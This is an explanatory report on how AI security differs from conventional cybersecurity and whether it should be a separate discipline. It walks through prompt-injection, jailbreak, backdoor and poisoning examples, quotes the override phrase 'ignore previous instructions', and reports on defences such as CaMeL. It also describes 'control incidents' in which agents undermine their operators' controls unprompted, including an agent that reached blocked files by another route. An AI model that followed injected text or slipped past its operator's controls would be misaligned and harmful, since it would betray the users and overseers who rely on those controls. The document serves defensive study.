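# AI security as a discipline: how it differs from conventional cybersecurity and how its work is divided

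## What AI security means and what conventional security already does

AI security is the protection of AI systems against attack and misuse. An AI system is a model together with the data, software, tools and permissions around it. A bank's fraud detection system, for example, includes the model, the transaction records it was trained on and the program that blocks a card when a transaction's fraud score is high. Companies have protected ordinary software for decades, and much of that work applies unchanged to AI systems. People who treat AI security as a separate discipline argue that enough of it doesn't apply that AI systems need different methods, and perhaps different staff. Whether they are right depends largely on how AI security is defined and what conventional security already does.

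### Three things under one name

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, separates three activities in its December 2025 draft of the Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations that adopt AI. The first is securing AI systems. The second is using AI for defence, for example to sort through more threat reports than analysts could read. The third is resisting attackers who use AI. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) lists deepfakes aimed at a company's staff, fraud with generated text and autonomous agents that exploit software flaws as examples of such attacks. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, over several steps. From here on, "AI security" means the first activity, and this report discusses the other two only where they overlap with it.

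A case from 2026 shows why the separation is worth keeping. In August the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), the attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools, and the agencies advised operators to install patches, take the devices off the internet where possible, tighten access and watch for unusual activity. This advice applies whether a person or an AI wrote the scripts. The controllers are not AI systems, so protecting them is conventional security work, even though AI makes the attackers faster.

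Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, draws a similar line. AI can be the victim in an incident, a deceiver (in more convincing phishing, for instance) or a force-multiplier for either side. Only the first role fits the working definition that NIST shares with a playbook from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These roles can overlap, since an AI agent that a company uses to monitor its network is also another system that an attacker can target.

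Since the autumn of 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" under an executive order. The order's text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The change explains names such as NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What an attacker can damage

Security practitioners classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that only people with permission can change it, and availability means that legitimate users can access it when they need it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the same three properties to AI. It defines AI security as a system's ability to preserve them despite intentional attacks on its data,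 algorithms or operations. Its account also requires an asset worth attacking, an adversary and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can use.

The clearest AI example of a confidentiality breach is theft of the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because whoever copies them has the model. A thief may not need the file, since in model extraction the attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. An attacker can breach integrity by adding mislabelled samples to a malware detector's training set so that the detector misses one family of malware. Flooding a service with very long requests reduces availability by tying up the processors that run the model.

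Integrity is the hardest security property to apply to AI. An administrator can check a database record against a trusted copy. But even when a model's weights exactly match what the developer shipped, the model can misclassify an image that an attacker has altered slightly to cause the error (an evasion attack). There is no reference copy of correct behaviour to compare the model's behaviour with.

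### Security and safety

Lin and colleagues separate security from safety by intent, illustrating the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text by a public rule. Bob recomputes it and checks that the two match. This catches accidental errors but not tampering by Eve, who can alter the message and attach a fresh checksum. To detect her changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key that she and Bob share. The two problems need different tools because Eve, unlike noise, adapts to the defence. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, also sorts AI failures by intent, treating data drift and user error as accidental and poisoned data and stolen models as deliberate.

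The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" more broadly, to include malicious use, as Lin and colleagues point out. This wider usage seems more practical, because a person harmed by a system's output is harmed whatever the cause. Safety then covers harm with or without an adversary, while security deals with the adversary.

Jailbreaks are hard to classify as either security or safety failures. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write malicious code, but complies when the user recasts the request as a scene in a novel. Lin and colleagues count this as a security matter because the user exploits the system deliberately. But if a novelist who really wanted the scene typed the same words and received the same code, it would count as a safety failure under a test of intent, even though the flaw and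 the repair are the same. The user also hasn't broken into anything. They use their own account, the operator loses no secret, and the harm falls on a third party. The jailbreak defeats the trained refusal, which is itself a safety measure.

Institutions still have to draw the line somewhere, and where they draw it affects who responds to an incident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may split its revised incident guidance into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Under that split, a jailbreak could well fall into Part B with malfunctions, whereas Lin and colleagues would have classed it as a security issue.

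Conventional security practices can also inform the response to AI incidents that may not involve a human attacker. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes federal guidance for cases in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. The three agencies drew their practices from cybersecurity incident handling.

### Four functions of conventional security

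Many organisations plan their defences with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Since 2024 it has had six functions, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) lists as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Four kinds of daily work within the framework have direct counterparts for AI systems: data security, vulnerability management, threat intelligence and monitoring.

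Data security starts with an inventory. An organisation works out what data it holds and gives each set an owner and a label, such as public, internal, confidential or restricted. The label determines who may open the data, whether staff must encrypt it and how long the organisation keeps it. Each time a person or program requests a record, access-control software checks the requester's identity against a list of permissions. Good practice is to give each account only the access its job requires, so a payroll clerk can open the salary file but not the product designs. Filters also check outgoing mail for sensitive data such as card numbers. These controls rely on each record being a distinct item in a known place, so that the system can refuse access to it or delete it whole.

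Vulnerability management is a cycle of finding, rating and patching flaws. Security teams scan their machines for software versions with known flaws, test their own code and take reports from outside researchers. Researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. A public flaw normally gets an entry in CVE, a catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, and a type from CWE, a catalogue of kinds of weakness. Analysts score it from 0 to 10 under a common system, based on whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a click from the victim, and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability is at stake. Sensible teams also consider where the flaw is and whether anyone is exploiting it, so they patch a moderate flaw that criminals already exploit on an internet-facing server before a severe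 one on an isolated machine. The vendor changes the code, customers install the new version, and a second scan confirms that the flaw is gone. The NSA's 2026 guidance on defending against attackers who use AI still begins with inventories, patches and multi-factor authentication.

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, their aims and their methods that defenders can act on. Analysts examine malicious files, phishing messages and the remains of break-ins to extract indicators of compromise. These are observable traces such as a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) or the address of a server the attacker used. Companies share indicators through industry groups and commercial feeds, often in machine-readable formats. A company that receives a server address can block it the same day and search old logs for earlier contact with it. Indicators go stale quickly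 because an attacker can rent another server in minutes. Descriptions of attackers' methods last longer. One example is the August warning about the Siemens controllers, which described what the attackers were after and what the scripts were disguised as.

Organisations monitor their systems because some attacks will get through. Computers record sign-ins, program starts, network connections and file access, and send these records to a central store. Software checks the records against rules and raises an alert when one matches, for example when an account fails to sign in twenty times and then succeeds from a new country. Analysts in a security operations centre, often staffed around the clock, review each alert and close or escalate it. If the attack is real, they disconnect the machine from the network and reset the passwords.

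The difficulty is mostly that hostile events are rare. If ten of a million daily events are hostile, a rule that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand produces about 1,010 alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about 1%. Much of the work is raising precision without missing hostile events.

### The parts of an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. An application wraps a good deal of other machinery around it. A web shop's support assistant might work like this:

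1. A developer gathers training data, much of it from the public web, and adds examples of good answers.
2. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts such text well, and further training gets it to answer questions and to refuse certain requests.
3. The shop writes standing instructions, for instance that the assistant must never promise a refund above 50 euros. When a customer writes in, a program called the harness joins the instructions and the customer's message into one text, the prompt.
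4. The harness searches the shop's help pages, product reviews and old tickets, and pastes the closest passages into the prompt as well.
5. The model's output may be a request to use a tool: look up an order, issue a refund, send an email. The harness carries out the request with the shop's own credentials, pastes the result into the prompt and runs the model again.
6. The final output goes to the customer, and the shop may keep the conversation as training data for a later version.

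Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises operators to map these flows end to end before anything goes wrong, and to list the keys and service accounts that connect them. Much of what such a map shows is ordinary software, such as the order database and the mail server. These can fail in the usual ways, and the four functions apply to them without change.

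Other attacks work through data and text. Data poisoning is tampering with training or reference data to change how a model behaves. An attacker can do this at the first step, by publishing web pages that the developer is likely to collect, or at the fourth, by doctoring a help page so that it gives a false address for returns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the assistant might approve any refund, whatever the limit, when the message contains a certain odd phrase. The shop's tests are very unlikely to contain that phrase, so the model passes them. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering directly with the model's weights.

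A jailbreak enters at the third step, in the customer's own message, and the customer is the attacker. Prompt injection, in which text that a model takes in as material to process works as an instruction, usually enters at the fourth or fifth step. For example, someone leaves a product review containing an instruction to email the customer's order history to an outside address. The harness retrieves the review, the model produces the matching tool request, and the harness sends the email. Here the customer has done nothing wrong and is the likely victim. Some researchers, including Lin and colleagues, also use "prompt injection" for what a jailbreaking user types, so a count of prompt injections may mix attacks by users with attacks on them.

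The same review could just as easily have contained instructions to issue a refund or cancel every open order, which would have damaged integrity or availability instead of confidentiality. These attacks can succeed even when all of the shop's code works as intended, because the harness gives the model its instructions and the text it has to process as a single sequence of tokens, with no reliable marker between them.

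## How AI systems differ technically from the software security was built for

Most security controls depend on assumptions about how software behaves. Patching requires that someone can find the faulty code, and blocklists require that an attack will look much the same next time. AI systems break several of these assumptions, though in each case some older control usually still works.

### Instructions and data share one channel

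The closest conventional equivalent of prompt injection is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a recruiter's website looks up applicants by name, and its program builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may then return or delete every record. Developers solved this with the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a query with a gap for the name, and the database works out the query's structure. The program supplies the name only after that structure is set, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look for.

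LLMs have no equivalent cure, according to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which withholds most staff surnames. His example is a recruiting assistant that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text. Here it is next to the database lookup:

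| | Parameterised SQL query | Recruiting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | "Find the applicant whose name is ___" | "Score whether this CV meets our requirements" |
| The applicant supplies | Text in the name field | A CV |
| A hostile applicant adds | A database command in place of a name | Hidden text telling the model to approve the CV |
| The software | fixes the query's structure, then searches for the text as a name | joins the instruction and the CV into one prompt and predicts the next token |
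| Outcome | No applicant has that name, so the search finds nothing | The model may approve the CV |

A database engine has a grammar that separates commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can put tags around outside text, such as a CV, or train the model to give priority to the developers' instructions. David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely to succeed, but never to remove the risk.

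A parser's separation of instructions from data is guaranteed for every possible input. A model trained to predict the next token could also learn to separate them, since it learns many other distinctions that way, but the learned separation would come with no such guarantee. In work cited by Narisetty and colleagues, Zverev and others found that models don't separate the two well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this.

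David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, suppose a print service can open every file on a company's server. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the salary file can get its contents by asking the service to print it. The service can prevent this by checking the clerk's permissions rather than its own. That fix fails in an LLM application because the harness can't tell whether a tool request stems from the customer's message or from a product review in the same prompt. This is why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable".

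Access control on the tools still works. David C advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and designing the system so that its owner could accept the result. The recruiting assistant might be allowed only to write a score into one field, while a person decides whom to interview. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, an LLM may be the wrong technology for the job.

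He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Developers were slow to adopt the fix for SQL injection, and attacks peaked around 2010, long after researchers had described them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the victims of SQL injection, and reports that attackers have already used prompt injection to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant.

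### A flaw has no faulty line of code

To patch ordinary software, an engineer traces the fault to particular lines, changes them and checks that the rest still works. Some conventional flaws are hard to patch, particularly in hardware, but engineers can usually locate them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together. If the web shop's assistant approves a refund it shouldn't, nobody can find the one weight responsible and correct it. The developer can only train the model further, which changes its behaviour in general and may leave the flaw in place for inputs that the new training didn't cover.

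*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model with extra training to ignore instructions in outside data. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with attacks planted in the data, 1.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.0% on a newer set of longer and more open-ended tasks. In conventional software, a properly patched buffer overflow stays fixed when the user gives the program a longer task. Attackers who tailor their text to a defence succeed far more often. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of StruQ, another defence that works by retraining, in which tailored attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time, although StruQ's developers had reported rates near zero.

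Testers also have to look for flaws differently in AI systems. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divides an agent into four layers, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. A fixed rule can recognise a server running a software version with a known flaw. Finding flaws in the code of the agent's tools requires analysing what that code does. The agent's own weaknesses show up only when a tester interacts with it. No fixed rule can decide whether someone can jailbreak the model, so the tester has to try many attacks and count how many succeed.

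The practical solution is to move important rules from the model into code. If the web shop's refund tool itself rejects any refund above 50 euros, an engineer can again inspect, test and repair the code that enforces the limit.

### A security property holds at a rate

A file access check gives the same user the same answer each time, so passing one test is strong evidence that it will handle the next request correctly. An LLM application usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and the forbidden answer the next. This variation also hampers investigations after an attack. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a 2026 NIST workshop said that it makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

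A claim about a model's security therefore has to state how often attacks succeed, which depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The lower actual figures suggest that some targets resist almost every attempt while others fail within a few. An attacker who can choose among many targets will find the weaker ones.

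Newer models do better on standard tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 planted attacks on agents that used GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. However, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate reaches 0.4%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the result as general immunity, because adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model so far in large-scale tests.

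Checks outside the model still produce the same result every time. A payment tool that accepts only approved recipients will reject any other recipient, however many times an attacker tries. Limiting repeated attempts also helps, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the early failures can reveal it.

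### Attackers can reword an attack without end

A mail filter may compare each attachment's hash with a list of known malware, and a web firewall may look for strings typical of SQL injection. These controls assume that changing an attack's appearance takes some effort. That assumption was never entirely safe, since malware authors alter their files to change the hash, but an altered virus still has to run and do something that other software can observe. A prompt injection is just text, which anyone can reword. David C gives the example of a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions". There are infinitely many ways to rephrase the attack and get past it.

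Filters that use a trained classifier cope better than lists of phrases, but rewording can get attacks past them too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injected instructions. With an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0% got through after automated rewording. Rewording also raised the success rate against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. The underlying model matters a good deal, as only 4.6% of the reworded attacks beat PIGuard when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that they needed.

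Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request is less specific. In the GPT-4o-mini tests with PIGuard, reworded attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a to-do list said. A malicious entry on such a list looks like one more task, so it doesn't need to override the user's request.

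Attackers can reword a request without changing their goal, so checking the action is more reliable than checking the text. A transfer to an unknown account is the same transfer however the attacker phrased the request, and ordinary code can compare the account number with a list of known accounts. Text filters are still worth running as an extra layer against casual attacks. Users can help by making specific requests.

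### An agent can cause harm with no attacker present

Conventional threat modelling starts with who might attack, what they want and how they could get in. If a program does something harmful that its owner never intended, the likely explanations are a bug, a user's mistake or an intruder. An AI agent adds another explanation, because it chooses its own steps towards a goal and may take one that nobody asked for. A login check does not stop that step, because the agent's credentials are valid.

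US agencies call it a control incident when an AI agent undermines its operator's controls without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Harm from prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because an attacker gave the agent the instruction.

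TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party. Some of the causes were ordinary. In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

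Controls that limit what a program can reach don't depend on anyone's motive, so they also work well for AI agents. The agencies' October 2026 guidance recommends giving agents the least access they need, running them on machines that the operator discards after one use, and blocking all network traffic except to listed addresses. It also tells operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, so operators need to write the list carefully. Human review is a weaker safeguard for agents than for ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that agents can act faster than people can review what they do. A person would therefore have to approve a payment or deletion before the agent carries it out.

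### Securing the system around the model

The controls that still work are all outside the model. Engineers may therefore be able to secure the system that contains the model even if nobody can secure the model itself, which seems a strong reply to the NCSC's pessimism. David C would accept much of this, since he recommends safeguards that don't rely on an LLM. How much useful work an agent can do with those safeguards in place remains an open question.

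The simplest proposal is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. David C credits this rule to an exchange on X between Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista. Anyone can post a product review in the web shop, but an anonymous reviewer can't issue refunds or read order histories, so the harness should switch those tools off once a review is in the prompt. Narisetty and colleagues recognise the rule as an old one, the Biba integrity model, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that level of trust and may not change anything above it.

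The rule is appealing because nobody has to judge whether a review is malicious. But it would block many useful tasks that consist of reading something from outside and then acting on it. An agent that had read a supplier's invoice, for example, could no longer pay it. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a design called CaMeL that gives up less. It uses two models and an ordinary program. Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise today's product reviews and email the summary to Anna.

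1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools, but none of the reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and sends the result to Anna.
2. Ordinary software runs this program. It stores the reviews under a name, and the planning model never receives their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every tool call it checks this record against the operator's rules, for instance that private data may go only to people entitled to it.

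An instruction hidden in a review can still distort the summary, but it can't make the program send a second email to an outside address, because the planning model finished writing the program before the software fetched any reviews.

The original evaluation suggested that the defense had modest drawbacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within Debenedetti and colleagues' threat model.

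Tests in 2026 found larger drops in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied the design to each agent in a group that divided up professional tasks, using five different models. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In tests by Li and colleagues, no attacks succeeded against agents using the design, but those agents completed none of 60 open-ended tasks with any of four models. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53%.

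The results differ so much largely because the design requires a plan before the agent has read anything. Li and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a new plan partway through. They wrote all 60 of their own tasks to need one, for example because a checkout page asks the user to log in first. The way they built the test therefore almost guarantees a result of zero, which makes it a poor estimate of the loss a typical company should expect. A company could estimate its loss better by counting how many of its own tasks need a new plan partway through.

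Better planning can recover some of the loss. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner predicted what might appear and wrote a branch for each possibility. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

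The guarantee has limits. Foerster and colleagues show that an attacker who can't add a step may still influence which branch runs by placing something misleading on the screen. The design also trusts whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text reintroduces the original problem. It trusts the planning model too, so if that model writes a harmful step that nobody requested, only the operator's rules on tool calls can block it.

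Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap where one agent passes work to another. They connected three agents, each protected by the design. A coordinating agent obtained a summary of job applicants' details and pasted it into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the applicant database therefore reached the notification agent's planner, and the agent emailed the details to an outside address. Their repair sends the request and the data separately and stops the coordinator from mixing the two, which is essentially a parameterised query for agents. Across 949 planted attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the repair. One of the researchers had also worked on the original design, so an independent replication would be useful.

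Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security firm LaunchSafe, doubt the evidence for such designs more broadly, because most tests use fixed sets of attacks, and filters and retrained models once looked safe on fixed sets too. They tried a tailored attack on Progent, a simpler system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions, and only 2.6% of attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence, because they tried only one hand-written attack on a small model. Ma and colleagues, who had beaten the filters by rewording attacks, argue that designs that track where data came from are immune to rewording as long as the operator has written the rules correctly. CaMeL gave the best protection of the ten defences they tested, but with four of their five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

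This evidence supports the reply to the NCSC for work that someone can plan in advance, such as a weekly report or a routine payment. Nobody has yet shown how to keep both the guarantee and most of the usefulness for an assistant that must decide its next step based on what it has just read.

### What stays the same

Much of an AI system's exposure involves none of these differences. Yang and colleagues describe three examples, none of which they consider "exotic." Some owners leave model servers open to the internet without a login, so anyone who finds one can use its expensive processors and may be able to copy the model or tamper with it. Web servers sometimes publish configuration files by accident, which can reveal the keys to a company's accounts with AI providers. An attacker who compromises a widely used software package can put malicious code in the path of every request to a model.

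Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* after examining 854 machine-learning code repositories. The most common weaknesses included denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, all of which security teams have dealt with for decades.

The familiar remedies work here, although the tools may need updating. Yang and colleagues found that vulnerability scanners often have no entries for new AI software and misread its irregular version numbers. They wrote more than 1,400 rules covering over 75 AI components, which allow an ordinary rule-based scanner to check this software for vulnerabilities. The remaining work is routine and includes requiring a login on the model server, replacing any leaked keys and checking each package before installing it.

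## Whether AI security should be a separate function

A company that connects an AI assistant to its order database can have its existing security staff protect the system, hire specialists to work alongside them, or set up an AI security team with its own manager and budget. Governments have a similar choice about agencies and reporting schemes.

People who disagree about whether AI security is separate are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the work requires knowledge that security staff lack. Others are asking whether an organisation should give the work to a separate team, or whether the field needs its own institutions, such as centres that receive reports of flaws. The answers can differ. Cloud security, for example, requires specialist knowledge, but a company can keep its cloud specialists in the main security department and report cloud flaws through the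 usual channels.

### The case for separation

An article in the trade publication SC Media argues that because an AI system works out its own way to a goal, some of the points where a company could control it fall between existing teams. In the web shop, the identity team issues the assistant's credentials, and the application team checks the code of the refund tool. Perhaps neither team is responsible for deciding whether the assistant can issue a refund just after reading a stranger's product review. The article says such gaps become permanent when companies assign AI to existing teams without changing the controls those teams use.

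Existing tools also miss many of the attacks. A prompt injection arrives in a legitimate, logged-in session, so the traffic looks normal to a network monitor. Analysts usually spot an intruder by comparing activity with a baseline, which is hard to set for an assistant whose answers vary.

An SC Media article lists five problems that call for separate expertise: agents' authority, application security, governance, fraudulent content and the design of AI systems. Fraudulent content doesn't need to be on the list, because detecting deepfakes protects people from AI output and does little to protect an AI system. Traditional application security controls also cover more than the article claims. It says they directly address none of the ten risks on a 2025 list for LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. But that list includes compromised third-party components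 and unsafe handling of model output, and developers already scan packages for known flaws and clean untrusted text before a browser or database receives it.

Another argument for a separate function is that AI systems have flaws nobody can fix. In a working draft on AI policy, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) writes that nobody knows how to secure agentic AI completely. He treats any third-party input as potentially malicious. Existing processes for handling flaws usually end with a patch, so they are poorly suited to flaws that can't be patched.

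Some people therefore want separate institutions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which opposes the idea, reports calls for new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities. It also reports calls for separate AI bug bounties, with different rules, to pay outside researchers for the flaws they find. Advocates worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the technology is still changing quickly.

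Several proponents sell AI security products, so they gain if customers believe that their existing tools can't do the job. In SC Media's *Bridging the divide*, Dev Rishi, who manages AI at the security company Rubrik, argues that fixed rules and conventional software can't secure AI, and that companies need AI to govern AI. His evidence is that Claude Code, a coding agent on his laptop, used the Chrome browser to reach Google Drive after he had blocked its access. His block seems to have covered one route to the files and left another open, which is a familiar access-control mistake. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, calls the technology and its threats "fundamentally different".

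### The case for extending existing security

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argued the opposite in September 2025. They wrote about red-teaming, in which a group attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. They regard AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of the older practice of cyber red-teaming and want the two to merge.

Their main reason is that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Someone who wants the web shop's order histories could plant an instruction in a product review, but using a leaked database password would be simpler. Testers who examine only the model or only the software will miss one of these attacks. The weakness may also lie in a combination of parts that are each secure alone. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around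 them.

Sinha and colleagues also argue from history. Cyber red teams expanded their work to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices such as cameras and thermostats, and adapted their methods each time without splitting into new professions.

The history of computer security, by contrast, is a precedent for separation. Rob Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, recalls that computer security grew out of system administration. SANS began in 1989 as a cooperative for people who ran systems and networks and also had to protect them. Companies didn't widely appoint chief information security officers until the mid-2000s, and the US military set up its Cyber Command in 2009. By Lee's count, a workforce structure formed 15 to 20 years after the technology arrived. He thinks AI security could become as different from cybersecurity as cardiology is from radiology, but says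 that neither he nor anyone else knows whether it is a new field. SANS sells security training, and Lee's post advertises its AI summit.

The historical argument depends on whether AI is more like the cloud, which the security profession absorbed, or the early internet, which gave rise to that profession. The cloud changed where software ran and who controlled the machines, but engineers could still find a faulty line of code and fix it. The technical differences already described go deeper, so the cloud is a weaker precedent than Sinha and colleagues suggest. The early internet is also an imperfect precedent, because in 1989 there was no mature security profession to absorb the new work.

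Their reply to the argument from unpatchable flaws is stronger, because conventional security already manages some flaws of this kind. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Spectre, a class of flaws in this guesswork, lets an attacker's program infer secrets from traces that the discarded work leaves behind. Nobody can remove the whole class without giving up much of the speed. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is how networks tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. It was designed without a way to verify these announcements, so a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and divert their traffic. Too much of the internet depends on BGP for anyone to replace it. In both cases the industry fixes particular exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds further layers of defence.

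These examples show that security institutions can cope with a permanent flaw, but not that the remaining risk from AI will be as low. A Spectre attacker usually has to run code on the victim's machine, and a BGP attacker needs control of a network, whereas anyone who can post a review can attempt a prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues point out that companies aren't yet locked into insecure AI designs the way they are with BGP. That advantage will shrink as companies connect agents to more of their systems.

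The two lead authors work at the university's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. They therefore have some institutional interest in keeping the existing arrangements, much as the vendors have a commercial interest in new ones.

### Two groups of testers who rarely meet

Sinha and colleagues support their argument with data from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. They sorted the activities in these papers by the stages of a typical engagement. Before testing starts, the testers and the system's owner agree on the scope and rules. The testers then scan for machines and software, analyse which weaknesses they could use, and exploit them.

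| | AI red-team papers (99) | Cyber red-team papers (69) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scope and rules beforehand | None | Some |
| Scanning | None | Some |
| Analysing vulnerabilities | None | Some |
| Exploiting conventional software | None | Some |
| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

Some of this striking split may come from how people sort papers. If a reviewer files a paper under AI because it describes an attack on a model, every paper in that category will describe one. Many academics also test models on their own computers and have no client to agree rules with, so their silence about that stage doesn't mean they would skip it in a commercial test.

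The review also counts papers rather than engagements, and companies rarely publish the results of tests they pay for. If a team attacked both a client's chatbot and its servers, its work would probably not appear in the literature. Even if the 69 cyber papers were a random sample, finding no attack on AI among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 4%. The papers predate much of the recent spread of agents. The review shows that the two research communities publish about different parts of a system, but it can't show how often real testers miss the connection between them.

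*From Firewalls to Frontiers* also gives more specific examples of what each group could learn from the other. Critics of jailbreak research complain that researchers measure small gains in attack success without asking whether the attacker could get the same information from a web search. A cyber red team would start with a particular attacker's goals and resources, so it would probably consider web search. Cyber teams can also use large, well-maintained toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while many AI testing tools are research code that nobody maintains.

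Cyber teams also need to learn how to design tests for systems that behave differently from one run to the next, and how to look for failures that appear only in rare conditions. Some tests require outside experts, such as virologists when the concern is biological weapons. Testers who spend weeks getting a model to produce disturbing material may also need psychological support, which network penetration testers rarely need.

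### Whether ordinary failures matter more

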